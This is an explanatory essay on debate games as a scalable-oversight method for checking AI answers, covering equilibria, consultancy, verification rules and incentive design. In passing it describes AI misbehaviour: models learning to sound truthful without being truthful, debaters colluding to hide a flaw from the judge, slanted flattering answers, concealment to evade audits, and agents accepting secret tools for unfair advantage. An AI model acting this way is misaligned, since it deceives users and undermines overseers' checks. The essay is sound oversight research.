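# Debate games as a check on AI answers and as an incentive to give useful ones

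## What is a debate game, and what can it be used for?

A debate game is a contest in which two AI systems argue over the answer to a question before a judge, whose verdict divides a reward between them. The judge can be a person or another AI model, and usually knows less than the debaters. AI safety researchers study these games as a way to get reliable answers from systems whose work people cannot easily check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

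Some mistakes by AI systems are easy to catch. In February 2023, Google's chatbot Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system (Quanta Magazine, *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*). Anyone could look that up and find it false. It is much harder to check a proof that runs to thousands of pages, or a claim that one immigration policy would do more good than another. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the problem of supervising experts who have access to the truth but may not report it accurately. A common way of training AI models makes the problem worse, because it pushes them towards outputs that people rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful whether or not its answers are true. Researchers call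 the task of supervising a system more capable than its supervisor scalable oversight, and debate is one proposed method.

### The 2018 proposal

In the game that Irving and colleagues described, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, and each debater tries to maximize its chance of winning. The judge also needs some instruction about what winning means, and Irving and colleagues suggested "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

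"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali, which is warmer. The judge leans towards Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater gives up because they no longer expect any further statement to change the judge's mind. It does not stop when the judge feels sure, because the judge may have felt sure of Bali before hearing about the passport, and sure of Alaska before hearing about the expedited service.

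A debater who changes its answer halfway loses. If Alice dropped Alaska and proposed Hawaii, she would be admitting that Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. This rule keeps the debate to a single line of argument, whereas an ordinary discussion might also cover beaches, prices and the weather. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. The best opening move depends on far more possible continuations than a novice could examine, but a novice can watch two strong players play out one of them and count the score at the end. Irving and colleagues also proved that, with perfect play, a judge with limited computing time could settle any problem in a very large class known as PSPACE.

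The proposal depends on its central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A game played informally at OpenAI shows why one might believe this. Two players see a photograph of a cat, and a judge does not. Alice says that it shows a cat, and that a small rectangle she has drawn contains the cat's green eye. Bob has to argue that it shows a dog, so he says that the green patch is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would continue to the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now has to invent another explanation that fits both the picture and what he has already said, while Alice only has to keep describing what is there. Each player may also reveal one pixel of the photograph, which cannot be faked, so the debate can end with evidence that the judge sees directly. OpenAI's announcement of the proposal, *AI safety via debate* (2018), reports that the honest player tended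 to win.

A photograph is an easy case for an honest debater, because all the facts are in the image and checking a single pixel can settle a dispute. Irving and colleagues treated the central claim as something to test in each setting, and their own first experiment, on images of handwritten digits, was small. OpenAI also warned that people might be poor judges, either because even the simplest disputed fact is too hard for them or because they believe what they want to believe.

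### What the debaters stand to gain

The game is zero-sum: whatever one player gains, the other loses, as in chess. Bob therefore gains from every flaw in Alice's case that he can get the judge to see, and the two have nothing to gain by sparing each other. The incentives are the same if the payoffs always add up to a constant other than zero. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) give one player the fraction *r* of the judge's votes and the other 1 − *r*, so the sum is always one.

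To predict how such a game will go, researchers look for its Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Suppose Bali beats every other destination when both sides argue as well as they can. Then it is an equilibrium for Alice and Bob to both propose Bali, since they tie and either would lose by switching to another destination. If both propose Alaska, they are not in equilibrium, because either could win by switching to Bali.

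Irving and colleagues hoped that in every equilibrium of a debate game both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they could, each looking for details that the other had missed. The definition of equilibrium does not guarantee this. The reasoning in the last paragraph would still hold if Bali were a terrible choice that happened to sound best under questioning. An equilibrium favors the truth only if the central claim holds, which is that a false answer will meet a rebuttal that the judge accepts. Irving and colleagues also hoped that AI systems could find such an equilibrium by self-play, in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself. Self-play had worked very well for Go, though OpenAI noted that it was not guaranteed to lead to optimal play or correct statements in debate.

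Each debater chooses which answer to defend, and both may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. In a courtroom or a school debating contest, by contrast, someone must usually speak for the weaker side. Irving and colleagues considered the free choice an advantage, because training then never rewards a system for defending an answer that someone else picked for being false. Experimenters often assign one debater the wrong answer anyway, because an honest debater that beats every liar is evidence that honesty is the best strategy, and this would be hard to see if both debaters agreed.

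### Choosing an answer and arguing for it

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, define the debate game mathematically and divide it into two phases. In the answering phase, both debaters choose an answer at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. In the argumentation phase, they take turns making arguments. The judge can then make one check on the world, such as comparing the menus of two restaurants, before dividing the reward between the debaters. The judge adopts the answer of the debater who receives more.

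The split makes the game easier to analyse. Once the two answers are fixed, the rewards depend only on the arguments that follow. So for each pair of answers, one can work out what each debater would receive if both argued perfectly, and put the results in a table with one row and one column for each possible answer. Choosing an answer is then a small game whose rewards are given in that table. A debater that understands the rules picks the answer that will do best in the argument that follows.

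The two phases also call for different abilities. Choosing a good answer takes knowledge of the subject, while arguing takes skill at finding the weak point in a case and explaining it to someone who knows less. A system may have one ability without the other, so the system that produces an answer need not be one of the systems that argue over it. Irving and colleagues pointed out that once debates have been used to train a model, it is enough to ask the model for answers without holding a debate.

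The judge compares two answers, which is often easier than scoring one. To rate Alaska as a holiday destination from 0 to 10, a person would need to know the temperature, the cost, the beaches and the language, and then turn these into a number, deciding, for example, how many points to deduct for cold weather. Comparing Alaska with Bali avoids most of this work. The debaters can skip whatever makes no difference, such as the language if the traveller does not mind it, and discuss the features that do. The judge can tell that Bali's beaches are better than Alaska's without scoring either. If the judge can rank any two destinations correctly, a perfectly played debate finds the best one in two steps. Alice names a place, and Bob wins if he can name a better one.

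Two answers may be too dissimilar to compare with confidence. Irving and colleagues imagine Alice arguing this about Bali and Alaska, and they want the judge to reward her if she can make a good case for it. Also, even when both answers are bad, one of them wins, so winning shows at most that an answer is better than its rival.

### Three uses of the game

In answer verification, someone has an answer and wants to know whether to trust it. It may be their own best guess or the output of an AI whose workings they cannot inspect. They can have one debater argue that the answer is right and another argue that it is wrong. They can also collect rival answers, hold a debate between the original and each rival, and discard the original if it loses any debate. When an answer loses, the winning argument shows what was wrong with it.

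*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a form of debate that suits this purpose. A proposer solves a programming or logic problem and defends the solution. A critic studies the solution and says whether it agrees. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The critic need not offer its own solution. Because it can endorse a good one, both players can win, so the game is not strictly zero-sum.

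Training through debate uses the results of many debates to change a model. It suits questions on which nobody can grade an answer directly but a judge can tell, with help, which side has the better case. In a current example from Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues trained one model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, to play two parts, writing solutions to mathematics problems and writing short critiques of such solutions. A weaker model, which does not change during training, reads both the solution and the critique and votes eight times on whether the solution's final answer is correct. The votes set the reward for each part, and training uses both rewards to adjust the same model.

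The remaining use of debate is as an incentive. A person asks two capable AIs a question and tells them before they answer that the one whose answer wins a debate will receive a reward. If the AIs want the reward and understand how the debate will go, each has a reason to pick an answer that will stand up to attack, much as students study because they expect an exam. Both answers should then be good before the debate starts, and they may well be identical. In the ideal case, the person can adopt either one without waiting for the verdict.

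Using debate as an incentive resembles using it for training, and an AI might privately run thousands of practice debates to win the one that counts. But a debate used as an incentive covers a single question, typically with a human judge, and each AI picks its answer to win. Training uses many debates, most of them judged automatically, and an answer may be worth debating just because the model will learn from the result.

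The uses also differ in what is fixed when a debate begins and in who receives the reward. In answer verification, the answer being checked is fixed, and the reward goes to the debater that wins the argument, whoever wrote the answer. In training through debate, the judging procedure is fixed while the model's answers change from round to round, and the model receives the reward as changes to its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. With debate as an incentive, both answers are fixed before the debate starts, but their authors chose them with the reward in mind. The winning answer's author receives the reward, even if other systems did the arguing.

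### Consultancy, or advice without an opponent

To find out whether an opponent helps the judge, experimenters need a comparison without one. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as that comparison. The judge questions a single adviser, the consultant, who argues for one of two possible answers. The experimenters pick that answer at random, so the consultant defends the wrong one half the time. They also let the consultant write twice as much per turn as a debater, so that the judge gets as much text per round as in a debate.

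Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human ratings, in which one persuasive system faces one judge who knows less. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as that judge. Unlike the consultant, though, a chatbot is not normally instructed to give a wrong answer half the time.

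Those orders weaken the comparison because they probably make consultancy easy to beat, as *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Google DeepMind, 2024) acknowledges. That paper also tests open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses its own answer. Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy as their main baseline. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) includes another refinement, double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer side by side but neither adviser replies to the other. If debate still does better than double consultancy, the gain comes from rebuttal, since the judge sees both sides either way.

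### The other method called debate

A separate line of research uses the word "debate" for a procedure that has no judge. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), several copies of a language model answered a question independently, read one another's answers and then revised their own. After a few rounds the copies usually agreed. No copy gains by defeating another, so the procedure is closer to collaboration than to a contest. On arithmetic problems it reached about 82% accuracy, compared with 67% for a single model and 69% for a majority vote among the copies.

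Later work has questioned the value of the discussion. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared several versions of the method with a plain vote among five copies of a model, taken before any discussion. Averaged over seven benchmarks, one small model scored 72% alone, at most 74% with discussion and 77% with the vote. They also proved, in a simplified model of such discussions, that talking does not change each participant's expected confidence in the right answer. That simplified model assumes that participants update their beliefs based only on how many of their neighbours gave each answer, regardless of the quality of the arguments.

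Judged debate relies on arguments good enough to move a judge who would otherwise have decided wrongly, and that model leaves such arguments out. So the result of Choi and colleagues isn't evidence against judged debate, nor do the gains that Du and colleagues reported support it.

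## How does a debate test an answer that has already been given?

Suppose an AI has written a program meant to sort any list of numbers, and someone has to decide whether to use it. They cannot check the code, but they can follow an argument about it. That argument can be set up in several ways, and what the person can conclude from the verdict depends on the setup.

### Arguing that the answer is right or wrong

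In the simplest procedure, one debater argues that the program is correct and the other argues that it is not. The opponent might say that the program mishandles lists that contain a number twice. The defender replies that the program's last step handles repeats. The opponent then offers the list 3, 1, 3 and says that the program returns only 1, 3. The judge can run the program on that list and see who is right.

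If the opponent wins this way, the person should reject the program and knows what to fix. If the defender wins, the person knows only that this opponent did not convince this judge of a flaw. The program may have no flaw, or the opponent may have missed one or explained it badly.

A judge may also reject a good program because of a false objection. But an objection is specific, so a person can check it again before discarding the program, whereas a successful defence gives them nothing as specific to check.

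*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) applies a similar procedure to factual claims. In its hearings, an advocate and a challenger work from the same packet of evidence, and both must quote it. The challenger looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications. A fixed rule then turns the admitted findings into a verdict. The claim counts as supported if some findings support it and none contradicts it, and as refuted if some contradict it and none supports it. Anyone who doubts the verdict can look up the quotations. But the verdict depends only on evidence in the packet, so a claim can count as supported even if evidence elsewhere contradicts it.

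### Comparing the answer with rivals

One way to test an answer is to debate it against rivals and drop it if it loses once. This suits questions whose answers are better or worse rather than right or wrong. A traveler whose agent has suggested Alaska might debate it against Bali, Lisbon and Kyoto. If Alaska loses to Bali and the judge is right, Bali is the better destination and the debate has shown why. Bali may still not be the best choice, since it has not been compared with Lisbon or Kyoto.

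If Alaska wins all three debates, it has beaten only those three places, which may all be bad. Likewise, when a question has only one right answer, a wrong answer can beat every alternative on a list that omits the right one.

### The devil's advocate

Kovařík and Carey mention a variant of their game in which one debater sees the other's answer before choosing its own. Their example is the devil's advocate AI that Armstrong (2017) proposed in *Like this world, but...*.

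Armstrong imagines giving an AI the goal "make this world richer and less unequal." The AI proposes a future world that meets this goal. Nobody can inspect a whole world, so people look at a simplified model of it, a list of variables they understand and care about, such as human happiness. A world could do well on every variable and still be a horrible place to live, because the list might omit something important or its descriptions might no longer fit a world so unlike our own.

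The devil's advocate AI receives the proposed world and the model, and has to produce a statement that passes three tests:

- The statement accurately describes a difference between the present world and the proposed one.
- It adds something that the model leaves out.
- The person agrees that it is important. Armstrong also considers requiring that they find it both important and negative.

Other AIs may defend the proposed world, also using accurate descriptions, before the person decides whether the statement matters. If the devil's advocate loses, the person treats the model as a good description of that world.

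The same procedure would work on a holiday brochure. If the brochure for Bali lists the temperature, the price and the beaches, the devil's advocate might point out that the trip falls in the rainy season. If it can't find any such problem, the traveller may rely on the brochure, but they still have to decide whether they want the holiday it describes.

Armstrong assumes there is already a way to tell whether a statement is accurate and whether the person will understand it correctly. This is a large assumption, because the judge in an ordinary debate has no such test and has to work out from the arguments which statements are true.

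### A critic who may agree

An opponent who must attack will object even to a perfect program, so the judge can learn only from the content of its objections. In the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, the critic is free to agree, but it must take its position before either side makes a speech and cannot switch later. The judge can then learn something from the critic's position as well as from its reasons.

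How much the judge learns depends partly on what kind of mistakes the critic tends to make. Elasky and colleagues found that when their critics made mistakes, they usually endorsed wrong solutions rather than inventing objections to right ones. The judge should usually give such a critic's disagreement more weight than its agreement. A critic that can win by agreeing may also have less reason to search for a flaw than an opponent that can win only by finding one.

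The debate can be very short. In the pairs of models for which debate helped, adding rebuttals to the debaters' opening statements left the judge's verdict unchanged at least 94% of the time.

### How much a survived debate should raise confidence

Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of an AI's answers are right, and that a right answer survives a debate 95% of the time and a wrong one 50% of the time. Out of 100 answers, 57 right ones and 20 wrong ones survive, so a surviving answer has a 74% chance (57/77) of being right. Of the 23 answers that lose, 3 are right, so a losing answer has a 13% chance of being right. With these rates, a loss changes a person's confidence much more than a win does.

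Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives the general formula, which is a form of Bayes' rule:

odds after passing = odds before × (pass rate of right answers ÷ pass rate of wrong answers)

Here the odds before the debate are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The ratio of the pass rates for right and wrong answers is 0.95/0.50 = 1.9, so the odds afterwards are 2.85, which is the same 74%. If right and wrong answers passed equally often, the ratio would be 1 and a pass would leave the odds unchanged. Reducing the pass rate of wrong answers would help more than raising that of right ones. If right answers always passed, the ratio would rise only from 1.9 to 2. If wrong answers passed 10% of the time instead of 50%, it would rise to 9.5, and passing one debate would raise confidence in an answer to 93%.

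If the judge's errors are independent, each debate that an answer survives multiplies the odds that it is correct by 1.9. After five debates, the odds reach about 37 to 1, or 97%. Independence means that a judge who has accepted a wrong answer in one debate is no more likely to accept it in the next. If the same errors recur, any wrong answer that survives the first debate will also survive the other four, so confidence stays at 74%. Aksu proves that checks which all use the same evidence can never support a better decision than the best one available from that evidence.

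Real cases probably lie somewhere in between. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) separates errors that a family of critics can detect from errors in a blind spot that all of them share. Suppose 10 of the 40 wrong answers are in the blind spot and always survive, while each of the other 30 has a one-in-three chance of surviving any debate. After one debate, 20 wrong answers remain, and confidence is 74%, as before. After five, about 46 right answers and 10 wrong ones remain, so confidence is 82%. After twenty, about 22 right answers and the same 10 wrong ones remain, so confidence falls to 68%. The extra debates keep eliminating right answers by accident but never eliminate the wrong answers in the blind spot. Shrinking the blind spot requires new evidence, better tools, human experts, independently trained critics or formal proofs.

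### Choosing the rivals and the critic

An AI trying to win the debate should not supply the rival answers, because it could pick weak ones. It is safer to let the opponent choose a rival after seeing the answer. If the answer passes, the opponent tried to find a better one and failed to convince the judge that it had. The person can also collect rivals from several models and from people, and include the option of doing nothing, since a trip to Alaska could beat a trip to Lisbon and still be worse than staying at home.

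The easiest critic to obtain is another copy of the model that gave the answer. A copy can be useful because models are often better at checking answers than at producing them. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, models that solved 60–74% of the problems by themselves scored 76–91% when they judged whether a solution was correct. This gap somewhat overstates their advantage at checking, since a yes-or-no question is easier to guess correctly. The critic must also be better at checking than the judge is alone, and debate did not help in the two pairs of models where it was not.

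*VeRA* (2026) reports a large benefit from using several copies of a model. Five copies of GPT-5.2 examined answers to hard competition problems in mathematics. Each had a different task, such as solving the problem from scratch or testing extreme cases, and each had to make a new concrete check in every round. The group passed 64% of the right answers and about 2% of the wrong ones, while a single copy passed 52% of the right answers and 18% of the wrong ones. By Aksu's formula, a pass from the group multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 29, and a pass from the single copy multiplied them by about 3. But the group could use up to 25 calls to the model per answer instead of one, so some of the gain may come from the extra work and not from the exchange.

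Copies were less useful in *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026). Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, playing a skeptic, an advocate and a subject expert, decided whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. Ji tried several versions of their instructions, and 49 of 120 test items came out wrong under all of them. The copies' second-round arguments mostly resembled their first-round ones. The tasks may explain much of the difference between the two results. A new calculation can provide new evidence even if the same model does it, but Ji's copies could only reread the same passage.

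Adding more copies helps little. Aksu calculates that if the correlation between any two voters' errors is 0.1, a thousand voters are worth no more than about ten independent ones.

### Should one loss be fatal?

In the example with independent errors, an answer that wins all five debates is very likely to be right. But requiring five wins also rejects 14 of the 60 right answers. The table compares this rule with more lenient ones, applied to the same 60 right and 40 wrong answers.

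| Rule | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Chance that an accepted answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win one debate | 57.0 | 20.0 | 74% |
| Win all five | 46.4 | 1.3 | 97% |
| Win at least four of five | 58.6 | 7.5 | 89% |
| Win at least three of five | 59.9 | 20.0 | 75% |

Going by the majority result of several debates barely improves on a single debate. A wrong answer has an even chance of winning each debate, so it also has an even chance of winning most of them.

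Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, found the same pattern when models checked mathematical proofs. Majority voting among repeated checks made almost no difference. They did better by rejecting a proof whenever any check found an error. In their best version, a model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter. With GPT-5-mini as the checker, the share of flawed proofs it caught rose from about 68% to 84%, while the share of correct proofs it accepted fell from 92% to 86%.

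Huang and colleagues then read some of the objections to proofs that human graders had marked correct. Of the 20 from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small model, 18 were nonsense. Of the 20 from GPT-5, 2 were nonsense, 9 concerned minor errors, and 9 pointed out critical errors that the graders had missed. So it can be reasonable to reject an answer over a single objection if the critic is strong, but with a weak critic this rule mostly rejects good answers.

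A debate gives a good answer some protection from a weak critic, because the defender can reply to a bad objection and the judge can dismiss it. The person can protect the answer further by rejecting it only for a confirmed flaw, rather than whenever its defender loses the debate. For example, if the opponent says that a program fails on the list 3, 1, 3, the person runs the program on that list before rejecting it. This works best when the objection is much easier to check than the answer was.

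Ji's panel used nearly the opposite rule. Two votes in favour were enough to accept a claim, and the skeptic could veto it only if the vote was split. The advocate and the expert tended to make the same mistakes, and when they did, they could overrule the skeptic, whose job was to find the flaw.

### Inconclusive debates

Sometimes the judge cannot tell who was right. If the judge has to pick a winner, a guess will look like a finding. *VeRA* avoids this by letting each of five copies report that the answer is supported, that it is refuted, or that the reasoning is insufficient. The group accepts an answer only if at least three copies report that it is supported. Doubt can therefore prevent acceptance without counting as evidence that the answer is wrong. The drawback was that the group failed to accept about a third of the right answers, partly because the hardest solutions were difficult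 to confirm.

A stricter rule also checks the judge's reasons. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), the judge has to say whether each passage of evidence supports or refutes the claim, and how confident it is. A program changes a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" to "not enough information" unless the judge rated at least one passage as supporting or refuting the claim, respectively, with a confidence of at least 0.6.

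Allowing the judge to give an undecided verdict may not be enough. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that language models acting as judges give such verdicts too rarely, even when their instructions allow them. One of its prompts requires the judge to divide a claim into parts and assess each part before giving an overall verdict. This makes the judge less likely to miss that the evidence supports one part of a claim and refutes another.

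A person can also look for signs that a confident verdict is unreliable. Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the order in which the debaters speak and comparing the rewards. If the rewards change a great deal, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. In Ji's experiments, the panel's accuracy on one set of scientific claims ranged from 73% to 81% depending on who spoke first, second and third, though on the other five sets the range was at most four percentage points. A cautious person could hold each debate in both orders and treat it as inconclusive if the verdicts differ.

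The next step depends on how bad a mistake would be. Under a standard rule that Aksu describes, if accepting a wrong answer would be ten times as bad as leaving the question open, a person should accept only answers that are more than 90% likely to be right. With the rates in the example, an answer that survives two debates is 84% likely to be right, and one that survives three is 91% likely. An answer would therefore need to survive three debates, and three are enough only if the errors are independent. An answer that falls short can go to a stronger judge or a human expert.

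If the debaters are playing for a reward, the rules must also specify what they receive when the debate is inconclusive. Kovařík and Carey warn that penalizing both debaters to encourage clarity gives them a reason to collude. An opponent who has found a serious flaw that is hard to explain might keep quiet about it, because raising it could confuse the judge and leave both debaters without a reward. If an inconclusive debate counts as a draw, with the reward split equally, the game stays zero-sum and the opponent has no such reason to stay silent.

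## How does the prospect of a debate change the answer an AI gives?

Testing an answer can show that it is wrong, but then someone has to find a better one. To use debate as an incentive, a person announces the debate before the AIs answer, hoping that both will give better answers from the start.

Suppose the power went out in a town last night, and a person asks two AIs why. The true cause is that an old transformer failed. Lightning is a plausible but wrong answer, because there was also a thunderstorm. A fuel shortage is plainly wrong, because the lights stayed on in the next town, which uses the same power station. The person tells the AIs to answer separately. A debate between the two answers will follow, and the AI whose answer wins will get a reward.

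Suppose a person asks two AIs what caused a power cut, and one is inclined to answer "lightning". It can anticipate that its rival may answer "transformer" and point out that the lights went out an hour before the storm arrived. If it expects the judge to accept this point, it will answer "transformer" instead, and so will a rival that reasons the same way. Since the two answers then agree, the person can use either one without a debate.

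Training through debate can also lead a model to the same answer. Past verdicts have already changed the trained model's weights, so it can give good answers without anticipating a verdict. A promised reward works only if the model anticipates one, and the person has to promise it again with every question.

### What the incentive requires of the AI

A promise to a language model only adds words to its prompt and does not change its weights, so it works only if the model acts on those words. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) argue that if an AI's choices are coherent and stable, one can analyse them as if the AI were maximizing something, without settling what goals it really has.

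Some current models respond to a stated goal. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered twelve models secret tools for gaining an unfair advantage in games. GPT-4.1 always accepted a secret strategic hint when it was instructed to maximize survival and points, but accepted 14% of the time without those instructions. The eight open-weight models in the experiment behaved the same either way. This is only indirect evidence about debate, since nobody promised these models a reward for giving the better answer to a question.

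The AI must also predict how the debate will go. If it expects weak debaters, it can safely give an answer whose flaw only a strong debater would find. The person should therefore choose debaters at least as capable as the AIs that answer, and tell those AIs so before they answer. The two AIs that answer can also be the debaters.

### Choosing an answer as a game

Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. An answer that wins 80% of its debates against another and loses the other 20% has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The table uses invented numbers to show one AI's expected reward for each pair of answers, assuming both sides argue as well as they can.

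| This AI's answer | Rival says "transformer" | Rival says "lightning" | Rival says "fuel shortage" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (right) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Lightning (plausible but wrong) | −0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Fuel shortage (plainly wrong) | −0.9 | −0.8 | 0 |

The top row has the highest reward in every column. "Transformer" is the best answer whatever the rival says, so the only equilibrium is for both AIs to give it.

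Kovařík and Carey point out that if the speaking order is random and the rules treat both debaters alike, swapping the two answers only changes the sign of the reward, as with 0.6 and −0.6 above. Each AI then expects a reward of 0 in every equilibrium. An AI that plays an equilibrium strategy also expects at least 0 whatever its rival does, so it can choose well without guessing the rival's plans.

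Now suppose that the only record of when the lights went out is a technical log that the judge cannot follow, while everyone remembers the storm. "Lightning" then beats "transformer" 60% of the time. The reward for answering "transformer" against "lightning" falls from 0.6 to −0.2, the reward for "lightning" against "transformer" rises to 0.2, and the rest of the table stays the same. If both AIs answer "transformer", either can gain 0.2 by switching to "lightning", and once both answer "lightning", neither can gain by switching back. The only equilibrium is for both to give the wrong answer, even if both know the right one.

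The person would see two AIs agree, just as before. Their agreement is evidence only that both expect this answer to do best with this judge.

Sometimes every answer loses to some other answer. Suppose the judge also comes to prefer "fuel shortage" to "lightning" 70% of the time, which gives "fuel shortage" a reward of 0.4 in that debate. "Lightning" now beats "transformer", "transformer" beats "fuel shortage", and "fuel shortage" beats "lightning", as in rock-paper-scissors. Such a cycle could arise if a different consideration decides each comparison. An AI that always gives the same answer will lose to a rival that expects that answer, so each AI should choose at random.

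At the equilibrium probabilities, a rival gains nothing on average from any answer. In a cycle of three, each answer's probability is proportional to the reward at stake between the other two. This gives "transformer" a weight of 0.4, "lightning" 0.9 and "fuel shortage" 0.2. Dividing by their total of 1.5 gives probabilities of about 27%, 60% and 13%. A rival who answers "transformer" then wins 0.9 against "fuel shortage" and loses 0.2 against "lightning", for an average reward of 0.9 × 0.133 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.

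In this case, holding the debate is no better than picking one of the two answers at random. Against such a rival, each answer wins half the time on average, so the winning answer is right 27% of the time.

### Measuring whether the right answer wins out

A simple measure of a debate's reliability is the truth-win probability, the chance that the right answer wins against a wrong answer picked at random. It can be very misleading, because an AI that is trying to win does not pick its answer at random. Suppose a question has 1,000 wrong answers, and the right answer beats 999 of them and loses to one. Its truth-win probability is 99.9%. But if that one wrong answer also beats all the others, both AIs will give it.

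A low truth-win probability can be misleading too. If the right answer wins 51% of its debates against every wrong answer, its expected reward against each of them is 0.02, and the only equilibrium is still for both AIs to give the right answer. But the incentive is weak, because switching to a wrong answer lowers an AI's expected reward by only 0.02.

The truth-promotion likelihood avoids these problems because it is based on the answers AIs would choose. It is the probability that an AI gives the right answer if it plays an equilibrium strategy, picked at random when there are several. In the three versions of the power-cut example, it is 100%, 0% and about 27%.

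Suppose instead that "transformer" and "lightning" always tie, and the rest of the first table stays the same. Then giving either answer is an equilibrium strategy, and so is any mixture of the two. The truth-promotion likelihood is 50%. An AI might still lean towards "transformer", because it does slightly better than "lightning" if a careless rival answers "fuel shortage".

A debate is truth-promoting if the only equilibrium is for both AIs to give the right answer. When a question has one right answer and a limited number of wrong ones, the right answer must therefore win more often than it loses against every wrong answer. If it only tied with one of them, an AI could sometimes give that wrong answer without winning less often. This property is hard to confirm by experiment because a sample of debates can easily miss the one wrong answer that determines the truth-promotion likelihood.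 The same sample would still give a good estimate of the truth-win probability.

Some answers are only slightly wrong, such as an estimate of the distance to the Moon that is off by a kilometre. Kovařík and Carey allow for such errors with a tolerance, ε. They call a debate ε-truth-promoting if optimal play never leads to an answer more than ε from the truth, and they use this definition to study simple debates in which each argument reveals one fact about the world.

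*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) sets a standard for the rules of debates in which one AI answers questions and another disputes the answers. The rules succeed if, in every equilibrium, the first AI correctly answers almost all questions of a given kind. This is safer than averaging over equilibria, because nobody controls which one the AIs will reach.

### How often the person has to hold the debate

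If the AIs believe that the debate will never take place, the reward gives them no reason to answer well. If they care only about the reward, any chance of a debate is enough, since a worse answer can then only lower their reward. An AI with another motive needs a stronger deterrent.

Suppose an AI has learned to favour slanted answers that flatter the person, and giving one is worth 0.2 to it whether or not anyone exposes the slant. Winning a debate gives a reward of 1, losing gives −1, and a tie gives 0. A slanted answer loses to a straight one 90% of the time, so its expected reward from a debate is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, while a straight answer would have tied. If the person skips the debate, both AIs receive 0. When the chance of a debate is *p*, the slanted answer is therefore worth 0.2 − 0.8*p* and a straight answer is worth 0. The AI does better by giving a straight answer if *p* is greater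 than 0.2/0.8, or one quarter.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives the same kind of threshold for a solver that answers questions and an auditor that can send an answer for a fuller check, such as a debate. It borrows economist Gary Becker's 1968 argument that offenders weigh what they gain from a crime against the chance and severity of punishment. The calculation is the same in the paper's model, although the rewards act through training instead of a promise.

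The threshold depends on how well debates expose slanted answers. If the slanted answer lost only 75% of the time, its expected loss would be 0.5, and the person would have to hold debates more than 40% of the time. If it lost 60% of the time, its expected loss would be 0.2, and a straight answer would not be the better choice even if the person held a debate every time. The person could then raise the stakes, since doubling the reward for winning and the penalty for losing halves the threshold.

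Raising the stakes may fail if someone with their own incentives decides when to hold a debate. In the model of Agarwal and colleagues, a larger penalty makes the solver more careful, so the auditor finds fewer errors and has less reason to look for them. In equilibrium, the share of honest answers depends only on the auditor's rewards:

honest share = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) ÷ (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

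For example, if the auditor gains 1 for a catch, loses 0.1 for each audit and loses a further 0.5 for a false alarm, then 60% of answers are honest. A larger penalty for the solver reduces the number of audits but leaves this share at 60%. Agarwal and colleagues also show that training does not always settle at this equilibrium, and they propose adjusting the rewards as the two models change. With a promised reward, a simpler remedy is for the person to commit to a fixed rate of debates and decide at random whether to debate each answer.

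Choosing at random which answers to debate also prevents an AI from picking an answer that will escape debate. If the person debates only surprising answers, an AI can slant its answer in an unsurprising way. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) analyses a similar problem in models that report how much each factor influenced their output. If an auditor uses the reports to decide which factors to check, a model can avoid a check by reporting that a factor had no influence. Setting aside 10% of the checks for factors chosen without regard to the reports was enough to make truthful reporting more rewarding than complete concealment in almost all test cases.

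### When both AIs have the same motive

A person could save effort by holding a debate only when the two answers differ. If both AIs give unslanted answers, there is never a debate, but either would face one if it alone slanted its answer. The next table shows each AI's expected reward under this rule, including the 0.2 it gains when it slants its answer. It assumes that both would slant their answers in the same way.

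| This AI's answer | Rival answers straight | Rival slants its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0 | 0.8 |
| Slanted | −0.6 | 0.2 |

An AI does better by giving an unslanted answer, whatever its rival does. But each AI gets 0.2 if both slant their answers and 0 if neither does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. The debate rewards alone are zero-sum, but the AIs' shared motive means they can both gain by cooperating.

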